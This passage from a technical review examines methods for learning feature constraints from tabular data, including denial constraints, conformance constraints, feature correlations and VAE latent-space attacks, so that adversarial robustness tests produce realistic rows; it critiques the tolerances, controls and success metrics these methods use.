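In the zip code example, one person in Illinois shares a zip code with eight people in Washington. All nine rows are involved in conflicts, but removing the Illinois row resolves them all. At a tolerance of 7%, this rule passes when measured by the number of rows to remove and fails when measured by the number of conflicting pairs, while the income rule does the reverse.

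The gap can be much wider in a large table. If every row conflicts with 1% of the others, the pair rate is 1% but every row is involved in a violation. Both rows of a violating pair count as involved, so if a share q of the rows is involved, at most q² of the pairs can break the rule. A rule with a pair rate of 1% must therefore involve at least 10% of the rows. Limiting the involved rows to 1% allows violations in at most 0.01% of the pairs, so a 1% limit on rows is at least a hundred times stricter than a 1% limit on pairs.

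Ben-Tov and colleagues describe their tolerance in two ways. In explaining the method, they allow a share of row pairs to break each rule, but in their experimental settings, they allow no more than 1% of training rows to do so. FastADC, the program they used, measures the share of pairs. Xiao and colleagues chose this measure because they consider the count of involved rows too sensitive, and because finding the smallest set of rows to remove is NP-hard, meaning no known method does it quickly for every table. The program's public code page, RangerShaw's *FastADC*, lists a single error threshold and sets it to 0.01 in an example. Unless Ben-Tov and colleagues modified the program, they tolerated violations in up to 1% of pairs.

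Anyone who reproduces the method should also count exceptions by pairs of rows. The rule about previous and poutcome passes when exceptions are limited to 1% of pairs, but it would fail a limit of 1% of rows, because exceptions involve 19% of its rows. The tester would then lose the useful rule it contains about clients with no earlier contact.

A tolerance of 1% of pairs also allows for many errors. In the bank training data, nearly 200 erroneous rows could each conflict with every other row before a true rule exceeded the tolerance. But the miner cannot distinguish errors from rare, valid rows, so it would keep a rule that the same number of genuine clients contradict.

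### Ranking the rules

FastADC can return far more rules than an attack can use. Ben-Tov and colleagues reduce the list in five steps:

1. They draw a sample of 3,000 training rows, which cuts the number of pairs to about nine million.
2. They keep the 10,000 most succinct rules, meaning those with the fewest predicates.
3. They score each of these rules on succinctness, coverage, the share of pairs that break it and the share of rows involved in a violation.
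4. For each rule, they rank the training rows that could serve as its partner (the fixed row s against which the changed row is tested).
5. They keep the rules with the highest scores and the best partners for each.

Coverage measures how close pairs of rows come to breaking a rule. If many pairs satisfy all the predicates but one, many could have broken the rule and few did. A rule whose predicates rarely apply may have few violations only because the table has few relevant rows. Chu and colleagues introduced succinctness and coverage to help experts decide which mined rules to check first. A mined rule can hold in the table but not in general, as in their table of eight people, where a person's first name determines their gender.

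The score includes the share of rows involved in violations, which partly offsets the generous tolerance on pairs. If two rules are otherwise equal, one that puts every row in conflict with 1% of the others will rank below one that concentrates its violations in a few bad rows. The size of the gap depends on the weights of the four measures, which Ben-Tov and colleagues set by looking at the rankings that different weights produced. A tester with a new table would have to set the weights again in the same way, and two careful testers could end up with different rules.

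The cut to 10,000 rules comes before any scoring and depends only on length, so a long rule with no violations can be dropped while short rules with many exceptions remain. This could matter in a domain such as networking, where a limit may apply only to a particular combination of protocol, service and connection state.

### From a pair of rows to one row

An attack changes one row at a time, but a denial constraint applies to a pair of rows. Ben-Tov and colleagues substitute the changed row for t and a training row, the partner, for s. The partner's values are then constants, so the constraint becomes a test on a single row.

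If the partner is a client with previous = 0 and poutcome = unknown, which the dataset writes as −1, the earlier constraint on previous and poutcome becomes ¬(x.previous = 0 ∧ x.poutcome ≠ −1). This means that if the bank had never contacted a client before, the outcome of the earlier campaign must be unknown, which is true and is one of the reference rules for the bank data. If the partner instead had one earlier contact that failed, the constraint becomes "if previous = 1, then poutcome = failure", which is false because an earlier contact can also succeed.

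| Partner's previous and poutcome | Rule for the changed row | Other clients who break it | True in the domain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, unknown | previous = 0 implies unknown | 0 | Yes |
| 1, failure | previous = 1 implies failure | 3 | No |
| 1, success | previous = 1 implies success | 7 | No |
| 9, failure | previous = 9 implies failure | 0 | No |

The quality of the test therefore depends on the partner as much as on the mined rule. If every training row served as a partner, the test would reject all 19 invented clients with one or two earlier contacts, because each conflicts with at least one row. With one partner drawn at random, it would reject 0.79% of the clients on average, which is the pair rate. Choosing partners also saves computing time. With 5,000 rules and 39,000 partners for each, every changed row would need about 195 million tests.

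Ben-Tov and colleagues prefer the partners that agree with the largest share of other rows. In the table above, this removes the false rules about clients with one earlier contact. It does not remove the false rule about nine contacts, because only one client has that value and no other row can contradict the rule. That client therefore ranks as high as any of the 80 who give the true rule. A tester could reduce the problem by also requiring the condition to apply to a minimum number of other rows. Requiring at least five clients with the same value of previous, for instance, would rule out the client with nine contacts.

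Chu and colleagues' method for directly mining rules that contain constants has such a requirement. In a rule made up only of constants, each part must hold for at least a share τ of the rows. With τ at 5%, a rule about nine earlier contacts cannot appear, because only 1% of clients have that value. The true rule can, since 80% of clients have previous = 0, 20% have a known outcome, and none have both. But the check allows no exceptions, so the rule disappears if a clerk enters a known outcome for one client with no earlier contact. A tester would need to add a tolerance here too.

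Ben-Tov and colleagues keep 5,000 rules with one partner each for most of their experiments. On the bank data, this set accepts 88.3% of the test rows. More partners would let each rule cover more situations, but the added partners rank lower and bring in more false rules.

Once the partner is fixed, a denial constraint forbids a box in feature space, as the clauses in the previous section do. But the edges of this box lie at values from real rows instead of at the borders of bins, and the constraint can leave columns out. For example, the rule about previous = 0 involves two of the 11 columns and applies whatever the other nine contain.

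### Limits that boxes cannot follow

Some limits are not box-shaped. In the phishing data, for example, a page's shares of empty links and of links to other sites can add up to at most 100%. If s is a page with 60% empty links and 40% external ones, the constraint ¬(t.empty > s.empty ∧ t.external > s.external) is a correct test for any page t, since no page can exceed both values. The test rejects a page with 70% and 50%, but it accepts one with 55% and 48%, although these shares add up to 103%.

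More partners along the limit give more boxes, whose edges form a staircase. With n evenly spaced boxes, 1/(n + 1) of the impossible area remains uncovered. Nine boxes, with corners at (0.1, 0.9), (0.2, 0.8) and so on, cover 90% of it, and 99 boxes cover 99%.

The gaps lie next to the limit, where a valid row is most likely to end up after a small change. With nine boxes, the test still accepts a page with 60% empty and 50% external links, which add up to 110%. The attack by Ben-Tov and colleagues initially moves each numerical feature by at most one thirtieth of its range. That can turn a valid page with shares of 55% and 45% into an impossible one with about 58% and 48%, which all nine boxes accept. An equation, such as the one for total debt, is harder still to approximate, because the boxes have to bound it on both sides.

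FastADC may not find the rule that these boxes come from. It discards a rule if more than 1% of all pairs violate it, and it applies this test before a partner is chosen. Two ordinary pages can violate this rule. For example, a page with shares of 30% and 30% is higher on both than a page with 10% and 10%. Extra predicates could lower the violation rate, but each one would limit the boxes to part of another column's range.

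The rules that Ben-Tov and colleagues mined from the phishing data fit this account. They captured coarse dependencies, such as that a web address cannot contain more digits than characters, but missed finer ones between the shares of links. One reference rule of this finer kind requires two link shares to sum to less than 0.3 whenever a third feature equals 1.

Allowing comparisons between different columns would help with some limits. The rule about digits could be written as one comparison between two columns of the same row, which the format used by Chu and colleagues permits. FastADC's predicates always compare two different rows, so it could not state the rule this way even with a larger predicate space. It also compares two columns only if they have the same type and share at least 30% of their values, which avoids meaningless comparisons, such as ages with zip codes. Livshits and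 colleagues mention predicates with a multiplier, such as t.A < 2 × s.B, and warn that these would slow the search considerably. Even with a multiplier, each predicate involves only two values, so none can express a limit on the sum of two columns.

A tester who suspects such a limit can add a column for the sum before mining. The limit "at most 1" then becomes an ordinary range on that column, provided the attack recomputes the column after every change. But a tester who knows which columns to sum already knows the rule and can write it down.

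### Newer miners

Recent work has mainly made mining faster. *EviDC* (Zhou, Han and Wan, July 2026) updates a set of denial constraints when new rows arrive. It arranges the existing rules in a tree whose branches are sequences of predicates. It then compares each new row with the others one column at a time, and drops a pair as soon as that pair can no longer break any rule in the tree. On the Adult data, with 30% new rows, an update took about 19 seconds. Zhou, Han and Wan's own version of an earlier method, 3DC, took 30 seconds, and another, IncDC, took more than 17 minutes. These times exclude the initial mining and the preparation that each method needs.

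That speed would suit a tester whose data grows every day, but EviDC mines only hard rules. If a malformed row breaks a rule, EviDC removes the rule and tries to repair it by adding a predicate that excludes the conflict. The narrower rules about apples in the grocery table are repairs of the same kind. EviDC also handles only new rows, and Zhou and colleagues leave deletions and corrections to later work. Its predicates have the same form as FastADC's, so it cannot express sums either.

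Zhou and colleagues also list miners that use reinforcement learning to look for short and varied rules, and one that runs on programmable chips. Shorter lists of rules would be easier for an expert to check by hand, and faster hardware would allow a larger predicate space. The tester would still have to choose a tolerance and a partner for each rule, and both choices affect which rows the tester calls impossible.

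## Learning correlations, linear relations and column rules

Clauses and denial constraints cannot express a sum, so neither can require a total debt to equal its parts. Fariha, Tiwari and colleagues (2020), in *Conformance Constraint Discovery*, mine rules that can. A conformance constraint puts bounds on a weighted sum of a row's numerical columns:

lb ≤ w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d ≤ ub

### Linear relations

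Suppose a table lists four people's loan debt a, card debt b and total debt, in euros:

| a | b | total | total − a − b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 | 1,200 | 0 |
| 2,500 | 100 | 2,600 | 0 |
| 1,800 | 450 | 2,250 | 0 |
| 3,000 | 50 | 3,050 | 0 |

Fariha and colleagues place the bounds four standard deviations on either side of the mean. For the total alone, this allows any value from −454 to 5,004. But total − a − b is always zero, so both of its bounds are zero, and the constraint rejects any row whose total is off by even one euro.

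Fariha and colleagues find the weights with principal component analysis, a standard method for identifying the directions in which a table varies most and least. They show that the directions with the least variance, which analysts usually discard, give the strongest constraints, because a weighted sum that hardly varies has narrow bounds. Their method returns about one constraint per numerical column and takes a few seconds on 6 million rows.

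If two relations hold in the same table, the method may return a single constraint that combines them. On flight records, it found that 0.7 × arrival − 0.7 × departure − 0.14 × duration − 0.07 × distance is close to zero. This combines the fact that duration is the difference between the clock times with the fact that planes fly at about 500 miles an hour. An expert would struggle to check the combined constraint, and errors can cancel out. For example, a 1,000-mile flight that lands 110 minutes after it departs, but has a recorded duration of 70 minutes, contradicts both facts and still satisfies the combined constraint, though one of the other constraints may reject the record.

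A single recording error can loosen the bounds learned for an exact relation. Suppose 999 rows satisfy total = a + b and one more row has a total that is 1,000 euros too high. The standard deviation of total − a − b rises from zero to 31.6, and the bounds become −125 and 127. Using the smallest and largest observed values would give even looser bounds of 0 and 1,000. With 100,000 rows, the same error still leaves bounds of about ±13. A tester can remove the rows that fall outside the bounds and compute them again, which restores the exact equation here. These figures assume that the weights stay the same, but an error can change those too.

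Subgroups cause a similar problem. If half the rows come from a product whose total includes a 500-euro fee, total − a − b is 500 for those rows and 0 for the rest, and the bounds become −750 and 1,250. Fariha and colleagues split the table on each categorical column with at most 50 values and learn separate constraints for each value. This restores exact bounds for both groups, but only if one of those columns records the product.

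Splitting can also produce false equations. Five rows vary in at most four directions, so a group of five rows with ten numerical columns satisfies at least six exact equations by accident. The learned set would then reject almost every new row in that group. A tester should therefore set a minimum group size and merge smaller groups. The learned set also treats a category missing from the training data as a complete violation.

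This method handles limits such as "at most 1" poorly. If the sums of the phishing pages' empty and external link shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their standard deviation is 0.289 and the upper bound is 1.65. A page with 60% empty links and 50% external links then passes, although its sum is 1.1. On clean data, the largest observed sum would be a better bound, because no valid page exceeds the limit.

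Fariha and colleagues designed these constraints to warn users when a model's prediction may be unreliable, not to find impossible rows. They learned constraints from daytime flights, for which the difference between the departure and arrival times matches the flight's duration. For overnight flights, the two differ by about 1,440 minutes because the plane lands the next day. The average violation rose from 0.02% on daytime flights to 27.68% on overnight ones, and the error of a model that predicted delays more than quadrupled. The constraints correctly warned that the model was unreliable on overnight flights, but a tester who used them to filter out impossible rows would discard valid ones.

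### Correlated features

Tables of Android apps often consist of yes-or-no features, such as whether an app requests a certain permission or contains a certain call. In *Level Up with ML Vulnerability Identification*, Bostani, Zhao and colleagues (2022) learn which of these features depend on each other. Bostani (2025) describes the full procedure in *Rethinking the Security of Machine Learning in Malware Detection*. In this procedure, features with a correlation of 1 must appear together or not at all. Every other feature belongs to a group and must appear with at least one other member.

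An optimum-path forest, a graph-based clustering method, forms the groups:

1. It links every pair of features and gives each link the pair's correlation as its strength.
2. From each set of features with correlations above 0.9, it picks one at random as a starting point.
3. It scores each path between features by the weakest link on it.
4. It assigns every remaining feature to the starting point with the highest-scoring path to it.

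Suppose feature C has a correlation of 0.75 with starting point D, 0.65 with starting point A and 0.8 with feature B, and B has a correlation of 0.85 with A. The path from A to C through B scores 0.8, the lower of its two correlations. This is higher than D's 0.75, so C joins A's group even though it is more closely correlated with D than with A. Bostani reports that this works better than keeping all pairs above a fixed correlation. For numerical features, a regression model also predicts what value one feature should have when another changes.

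A correlation is not a rule, however. The three invented cases below each describe a pair of features in 1,000 apps:

| Case | Both | Only the first | Only the second | Neither | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The second feature requires the first | 50 | 350 | 0 | 600 | 0.28 |
| Developers usually use both | 475 | 25 | 25 | 475 | 0.90 |
| One app happens to have both | 1 | 0 | 0 | 999 | 1.00 |

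The only real rule has the lowest correlation, because many apps have the first feature without the second. Correlation is symmetric, so it cannot show which feature requires the other. The habit has a correlation of 0.90 even though 50 apps break it. The coincidence has a perfect correlation based on a single app, and such coincidences are likely when features are rare.

Bostani and colleagues do not expect real apps to satisfy every learned dependency, since a finite sample cannot represent all apps. Their method therefore flags an app only if the share of its features that satisfy their dependencies falls below a threshold. They report that it detected an average of 89.6% of adversarial rows across the GenDroid, ShadowDroid and Grosse attacks.

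That figure measures how well the method separates attacks from ordinary apps, not how well it recognises impossible rows. Bostani classes all three attacks as ignoring the properties of working apps, but an earlier chapter of the dissertation describes ShadowDroid as changing the apps themselves. If the changed apps run, their rows are valid. A defender would be right to flag those rows, but a tester who discarded them would miss real attacks.

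The dependencies also help in adversarial training, where developers train a classifier on adversarial rows so that it resists them. When an attack adds a feature without its partners, the method adds the missing ones before the row enters training. Bostani compares the result with training on rows that only have a size limit, and with an earlier method that lets some features change more than others:

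| Malware detector | Gain over training with a size limit | Gain over the earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 9.3% | 4.7% |
| DroidAPIMiner | 34.5% | 16.6% |
| RAMDA | 20.0% | 11.1% |
| R-PackDroid | 8.1% | 3.1% |

In another experiment, Bostani and colleagues retrained a detector on a wide variety of these rows. Its robustness to real modified apps improved by 77.9%, even though the attacker used modifications unknown during training. Training was up to 70 times as fast as with real modified apps. These gains are better evidence for the method than the detection rate, because the final test used real modified apps.

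Training can also tolerate mistakes in the dependencies better than a robustness test can, because a few impossible rows mostly waste effort in training but count as successful attacks in a test. *Improving Adversarial Robustness in Android Malware Detection* (2024) uses relations between features differently, to build a new feature space in which malware and its adversarial versions are more alike.

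### Combinations seen at least once

In their 2020 paper, Sheatsley and colleagues read the permitted combinations directly from network data. They first choose "primary" features, whose values limit what other features can be. They picked the transport protocols by hand, from their knowledge of networks and from the data. The program then permits a value under a protocol if at least one training row has both. The rules have this form:

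protocol = TCP ⇒ service ∈ Y₁ and flag ∈ Y₂ and …

In the small example with protocols and services, this permits exactly the four valid combinations, which the clause learner could not isolate at k = 1. A person chooses the primary feature, which removes the need to search through thousands of clauses.

However, the rules treat the other features separately. If, among TCP rows, SSH appears only with one flag and DNS only with another, the rule for TCP still accepts SSH with DNS's flag. A person could make the service a primary feature as well, but would have to suspect the dependency first. Recording errors and missing combinations in the data also produce wrong rules, as they do with the clause learner.

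### A learned encoder

Mathov and colleagues rely on a neural network to keep dependent features consistent. The network, an encoder f, turns each row into a list of continuous numbers, and its training is meant to capture how the columns depend on one another. They then train a classifier C on the encoded rows. Together, f and C imitate the model under attack, which may be a tree-based model without gradients. The attack looks for a changed row x* that minimises

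L(C(f(x*)), y) + ‖f(x) − f(x*)‖₂

The first term rewards a prediction that differs from the true label y. The second keeps the encoded version of the changed row close to that of the original row x. The attack does not change fixed features, and it limits the size of the change. The attacker then tries x* on the real model, hoping it gives the same wrong prediction as the imitation.

The formal version of the attack also requires x* to be sufficiently probable given its label, and the design relies on the encoder for this. But the distance term is only a penalty, so the attack can still produce a more distant row if that row causes a wrong prediction, and the encoder has no threshold for rejecting rows. The encoder was also trained only on real rows, so its training doesn't determine where it places impossible ones. A tester who uses this attack therefore needs a separate constraint set to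 check the results.

### What a column may hold

*Auto-Test* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) learns its rules from hundreds of thousands of columns in other people's tables, whereas the methods above learn from the tester's own table. The rules are structure constraints that specify which values a kind of column, such as cities, dates or web addresses, may hold.

Each rule has a condition for recognising a kind of column and a threshold for flagging values in it. One rule uses a text embedding, which represents words as numbers so that similar words lie close together. If at least 80% of a column's values lie within a distance of 1.2 from "seattle", the column probably holds cities, and the rule flags any value more than 1.35 away. In a column of towns, it flags the misspelling "farimont" but not "shakopee", an uncommon real name whose distance from "seattle" is between 1.2 and 1.35.

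Chen and colleagues generate over 100,000 candidate rules and test them on the collected columns. More than 98% of these columns contain no errors, so a good rule should rarely flag values in the columns it applies to. In their illustration, the rule about Seattle flags values in 10 of 1,000 city columns, but would flag values in 160,000 of 200,000 other columns. They then select a smaller set, 500 rules by default, that catches as many planted errors as possible within a limit on false alarms.

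They plant errors by copying values from one column into another, so the planted values are almost certainly wrong. When they inspected 100 planted values, 97 were recognisable as errors.

The selected rules did better than all 21 alternatives on two sets of 1,200 columns, but they still missed most errors. At a threshold where 80% of flagged values were real errors, the reported scores imply that the rules found about 22% of the errors in spreadsheets and 12% of those in relational tables. A tester who relied on these rules would have a much too loose constraint set. Each rule also applies to only one column, and both test sets left out numerical columns.

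These rules are more useful for cleaning the training table before mining. If someone types "Germany" into a column of US states, a list of permitted categories built from the observed values will include it, and the miner may discard a true hard rule because that row violates it. A rule learned from other tables can catch the mistake because it does not depend on the values in this table.

Language models are another source of outside knowledge. A model given only the column names "year of birth" and "year of death" could propose that the first cannot be later than the second. Chen and colleagues' comparison with GPT-4 is only indirect evidence about such proposals, because they asked it to find wrong values, not to write rules. The version they used in June 2024 found around 80% of the errors, but it also flagged many valid values, especially code names, abbreviations and in-house vocabulary.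 It scored zero at the 80% setting with every prompt they tried. Newer models may do much better, although they would also have to guess what an organisation's private codes mean.

A tester can check a rule proposed by a language model against the training table and discard it if many correct rows break it. Even if none do, the rule may still be wrong, just as a mined rule may be. A match between the rule and the data is stronger evidence if the model learned the rule from other sources. With public datasets such as Adult or NSL-KDD, the model may have been trained on descriptions of the same rows, so it could propose rules that hold only by chance in that dataset.

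## Searching for adversarial rows with a generative model

A generative model trained on a table can produce new rows that resemble the existing ones. A tester without a list of rules can limit the search for adversarial rows to those the model can produce, which serve as the learned constraint set. The attack changes the model's internal representation of a row, rather than the columns themselves, and the model generates a new row from the result. If the model has learned the dependencies between columns, the new row should satisfy them, including those that no rule miner can express.

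### A variational autoencoder for mixed columns

*Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (He, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) uses a variational autoencoder (VAE), which consists of two neural networks. The encoder turns a row into a list of numbers called the latent vector, and the decoder turns a latent vector back into a row.

Numerical columns enter the encoder after rescaling to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and each category enters as a short list of numbers that the network learns during training. For every latent number the encoder returns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. Training then draws the latent vector at random around the mean:

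z = μ + σε, where ε is standard normal noise

The decoder therefore receives a slightly different vector each time the same row comes up, and has to return roughly the same row each time. It returns a value for each numerical column and a probability for each category in a categorical column, where the finished row takes the most probable category. A decoded row therefore always has exactly one permitted category in each categorical column, but numerical values still need to be rounded where the column requires whole numbers and clipped to the permitted range.

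Training minimises a loss with four terms:

‖x_num − x̃_num‖² + L_cat + β · D_KL + α · L_cls

The first is the squared error in the numerical columns. The second is the cross-entropy, which is −ln p for each categorical column, where p is the probability the decoder gives to the correct category. It is 0.11 when p is 0.9 and 0.69 when p is 0.5.

The third term keeps the latent vectors close to a standard normal distribution. For one latent number it equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²), which is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1. Without this term, the encoder could place each row at an isolated point with almost no noise, and the decoder could produce meaningless rows for the points in between. The fourth term is the error of a small classifier that predicts the row's label from z. He and colleagues add this term so that rows with different labels occupy different parts of the latent space, and they discard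 the classifier after training. Adding the term reduced the squared error in the numerical columns on all six of their datasets.

Two settings weaken the idea that decoded rows must lie where real rows lie. First, β is only 0.001 on the Adult data. A latent number with μ = 3 and σ = 0.1, far from the standard normal, adds about 0.006 to the loss, so the network can leave wide gaps between rows if this helps it reproduce them. Second, the latent vector is sometimes at least as long as the row, with 16 numbers for the 12 columns of Adult and eight for the eight columns of Electricity, a dataset on electricity prices. With that many latent numbers, the decoder can produce rows that fill the whole feature space, and only its training discourages this.

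### Shifting the latent vector

The attack freezes both networks and looks for a shift δ of the latent vector:

1. It encodes the row x and takes the mean as its latent vector z.
2. It sets δ to zero.
3. It decodes z + δ into a row x̃ and computes the classifier's score Z for each label.
4. It adjusts δ by following the gradient of the loss below, and returns to step 3.
5. It stops after 300 rounds, or earlier if δ has almost stopped changing, and decodes the final vector.

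The loss, adapted from an image attack by Carlini and Wagner, is

λ · max(Z_y − max_{i≠y} Z_i + κ, 0) + ‖δ‖²

Here y is the true label. The first term is the amount by which the true label's score exceeds the highest score of any other label, and it falls to zero once another label's score is at least as high. He and colleagues set the extra margin κ to 0. The second term keeps the shift small. Choosing the most probable category has no useful gradient, so any search of this kind has to work with the category probabilities and pick a category at the end, which can undo the change in the predicted label.

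The weight λ affects how often the attack succeeds. Suppose the true label leads by 1.5 and the shortest shift that changes the label has length 1.3. With λ = 1, leaving the row alone gives a loss of 1.5, but changing the label gives 1.69. Minimizing the loss then keeps the original label, even though an adversarial row exists. When He and colleagues varied the settings on Adult, raising λ from 0.5 to 1 increased the success rate from 52% to 67% and nearly doubled the average length of the shift. They used one group of settings for the main experiments, so the rates below are not the highest the method can reach.

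### Success rates on six datasets

He and colleagues attacked three kinds of model: a multilayer perceptron (an ordinary neural network), a soft decision tree (whose probabilistic branches give it gradients), and TabTransformer (which applies the attention mechanism used in language models to table columns). They attacked about 500 test rows per dataset, or 152 for the small German credit dataset. The phishing dataset here is a different one from the dataset with 48 features. The success rates in the table are for the multilayer perceptron. R² is the share of variation in the numerical columns that remains after encoding and decoding.

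| Dataset | Rows | Latent attack | PGD | R² | Categories decoded correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 30,162 | 51.0% | 95.8% | 0.97 | 98.6% |
| Phishing | 11,430 | 98.0% | 96.8% | 0.83 | 95.5% |
| PenDigits (handwriting) | 10,992 | 90.8% | 85.4% | 0.94 | no categories |
| German credit | 1,000 | 9.4% | 89.5% | 0.79 | 73.9% |
| Electricity | 45,312 | 80.2% | 62.6% | 0.94 | 99.9% |
| Covertype (forests) | 581,012 | 88.7% | 95.0% | 0.97 | 99.99% |

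Across all three models, the latent attack beat projected gradient descent (PGD) in seven of 18 comparisons, including every comparison on Electricity. It lost every comparison on Adult and German credit.

The two attacks worked under different limits, so these comparisons don't show which would be stronger under equal conditions. PGD could move each feature by up to 0.5, a generous limit that He and colleagues describe as half the feature's range. The latent attack has no limit on the original columns, only a penalty on the latent shift, which could explain part of its lead on Electricity. PGD could also break any relation between columns, so 95.8% on Adult probably overstates the model's weakness. Neither figure is a reliable estimate of the share of valid rows that an attacker could exploit.

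He and colleagues attribute the poor results on German credit to its size, saying that 700 training rows are too few for a good VAE. The VAE does reconstruct rows badly. It gets 73.9% of categories right, so a decoded row has, on average, almost three wrong values in its 11 categorical columns before the attack changes anything. If the errors were independent, only about 4% of decoded rows would have every category correct.

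Bad reconstruction limits the search because the attack can only reach rows that the decoder can produce. If the decoder replaces a borrower's unusual details with typical ones, the search never reaches rows close to the real one, where the classifier's mistakes may be. The fourth term of the loss may make this problem worse, since it rewards latent vectors that make the label obvious. Decoded rows could then be clearer examples of their label than the originals, which would make the classifier's predictions harder to flip.

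But reconstruction does not explain all the differences between datasets. The VAE reproduces both kinds of column better for Adult than for the phishing pages, yet the attack succeeds on 51.0% of Adult rows and 98.0% of phishing rows. The distance between typical rows and the classifier's boundary must also matter, as must the penalty on the shift.

### Decoding without a shift

Encoding and decoding a row alters it even if the attack does nothing, and can alter it enough to change the label. As a control, a tester should therefore decode the unshifted vector z, pass the result to the classifier, and count the rows that get a new label. The paper by He and colleagues doesn't report this number.

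The control matters because the attack counts a row as a success even when decoding alone changes its label. If the classifier mislabels the decoded row at δ = 0, the loss and its gradient are both zero there, so the shift δ stays at zero and the attack returns the plain reconstruction. Suppose a test starts with 500 correctly labelled rows, and decoding alone changes the label on 90 of them. If the attack reports 255 successes (51%), the search found only 165 of them, from the other 410 rows (40%).

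This control matters most for the phishing result. Decoding gets 95.5% of categories right, so a page with 29 categorical columns comes back with 1.3 wrong categories on average. If the errors are independent, about three quarters of the pages have at least one. These errors may explain some of the attack's 98.0% success rate. The problem can't be large on German credit, because decoding alone can't account for more than the 9.4% that the attack achieved. On Adult, He and colleagues also tried an older latent attack, DeltaZ, with the same VAE, and it succeeded on only 3.8% of rows against TabTransformer, so decoding alone probably changes few labels there.

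He and colleagues do report a related figure, the accuracy delta, which is how much accuracy a classifier loses when it is trained on decoded rows instead of the original ones. The loss is 0.3 percentage points on Adult and 1.8 on the phishing data. But training on decoded rows lets the classifier adapt to their distortions, which the model under attack cannot do. Accuracy can also stay the same while many rows change label, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. The paper's own comparison with another generator shows that the accuracy delta is a poor guide to what happens to individual rows. That generator had a smaller delta, 0.04 points, even though it kept only 45% of the variation in the numerical phishing columns, against the VAE's 83%.

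Another control is to shift the latent vector by the same distance as the attack does, but in a random direction. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* makes the equivalent comparison for attacks that change the columns directly. On traffic from household devices, its optimised attack fooled XGBoost, a tree-based model, on 64.7% of rows, while random noise of the same size fooled it on 26.1%. On another network dataset, large amounts of random noise fooled the pretrained model TabICL almost as often as the attack did. A high success rate in that case shows that the model is sensitive to any change, and is weak evidence that the attack chooses its changes well.

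The success formula also counts every row whose final label differs from the true one. Unless the tester starts with rows the model labels correctly, the rate includes mistakes the model made before the attack.

### How many columns the attack changes

An attacker usually wants to change few columns, but a latent shift can affect all of them at once. On Adult, the attack changed an average of 4.66 of the 12 columns. He and colleagues tried to lower this number in three ways:

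- A smooth penalty on the number of changed columns left it between 4.65 and 4.88.
- A penalty on the total size of the changes reduced that size by 43%, but the number of changed columns only fell to 4.55, and the success rate dropped from 51% to 29%.
- A search that restored original values one by one, as long as the row still fooled the classifier, helped for only one pair of dataset and model.

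They conclude that most of the changes are necessary for the attack, but a simpler explanation is possible. Adult has four numerical columns, and a decoder hardly ever returns a number exactly, so if every small difference counts as a change, the total starts at about four before any shift. The settings may also explain why the restoring search failed. With κ = 0, the attack stops as soon as two labels tie, so restoring almost any column could return the row to its original label.

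A tester could avoid the first problem by decoding both z and z + δ and adding the difference to the original row. Reconstruction errors would then largely cancel. However, the new row would no longer be a direct decoder output, so it would need a separate check.

### Why a decoder can produce impossible rows

A decoder is a smooth function, so a small change in the latent vector causes a small change in its numerical outputs and probabilities, but many rules are abrupt. In the bank data, a client with no earlier contact must have the outcome "unknown". On a straight path through the latent space from a client with no earlier contact (t = 0) to one with a single failed contact (t = 1), the decoded number of contacts might be t, and the probability of "unknown" might be (1 − t)². The number of contacts rounds to 1 from t = 0.5, but the probability of "unknown" falls below one half at t = 0.29.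 Between these points, the decoder returns a client with no earlier contact and a failed earlier campaign, which breaks the rule. Both outputs would have to switch at the same point to prevent this, and no term in the loss requires that.

Decoded rows violate equations more often. The typical error in Adult's numerical columns is about 0.18 standard deviations. In the small table of debts from the previous section, an error of that size in the total would be about 120 euros, so a decoded total would almost never equal the sum of its parts. Decoding errors rarely break an inequality that real rows satisfy by a wide margin, but they often break one when many rows lie exactly on the limit. If a hospital measured a patient's haemoglobin once, the recorded maximum equals the minimum, and the smallest error in the wrong direction puts the maximum below the minimum. With five such pairs and independent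 errors, only about 3% of decoded rows would satisfy all five inequalities.

In *How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?*, Stoian, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2024) trained five generators on six datasets, each with four to 31 known rules, and counted the generated rows that broke at least one rule. Three of the generators are generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network turns random noise into rows and a second learns to tell them from real ones. The other two are TVAE, a variational autoencoder for tables, and GOGGLE, which learns a graph of related columns.

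| Dataset | WGAN | TableGAN | CTGAN | TVAE | GOGGLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL (phishing) | 11.1% | 4.9% | 3.1% | 3.0% | 5.9% |
| WiDS (hospital patients) | 98.2% | 96.4% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 78.2% |
| LCLD (loans) | 100.0% | 6.1% | 11.8% | 3.9% | 13.1% |
| Heloc (home credit) | 57.0% | 45.6% | 41.6% | 55.5% | 47.3% |
| FSP (steel plates) | 70.7% | 71.6% | 74.3% | 66.4% | 63.7% |
| News (online articles) | 45.6% | 72.6% | 54.3% | 50.3% | 44.8% |

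TVAE broke a rule in 3.0% of its phishing rows and 99.9% of its hospital rows, so a tester can't infer a generator's reliability from results on other data. The true rates may be higher, because these count only violations of rules the researchers knew.

The generators produced these rows from random noise. An attack that starts from a real row and makes a small latent shift may break fewer rules. He and colleagues check whether their rows are statistical outliers but not whether they obey rules, so their results don't settle this. They also write that a VAE has theoretical guarantees that its outputs stay within the data distribution, but the loss only rewards good reconstruction on average, which doesn't guarantee this for any single row.

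### Constraint layers

Stoian and colleagues follow the generator with a constraint layer that repairs each row to satisfy rules the tester already knows. The rules must be linear inequalities over numerical columns, such as "the maximum is at least the minimum".

Suppose that the minimum must also exceed 5. The layer fixes the columns in a chosen order, here the maximum first. Before doing so, it combines the two rules into a third that involves only the maximum, which must exceed 5. It then moves each column to the nearest value allowed by the rules and the columns already fixed. If the smallest permitted step above a strict limit is 0.1, a row with a maximum of 7 and a minimum of 3 becomes (7, 5.1), and a row with 3 in both columns becomes (5.1, 5.1). Without the combined rule, the layer would have left the second row's maximum at 3, and no minimum could then satisfy both original rules.

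The order in which the layer handles the columns determines which ones change. A row with a maximum of 3 and a minimum of 7 becomes (5.1, 5.1) if the layer starts with the maximum, and (7, 7) if it starts with the minimum. The layer treats an equation as two inequalities, so if it handles total debt last, it replaces the total with the sum of its parts.

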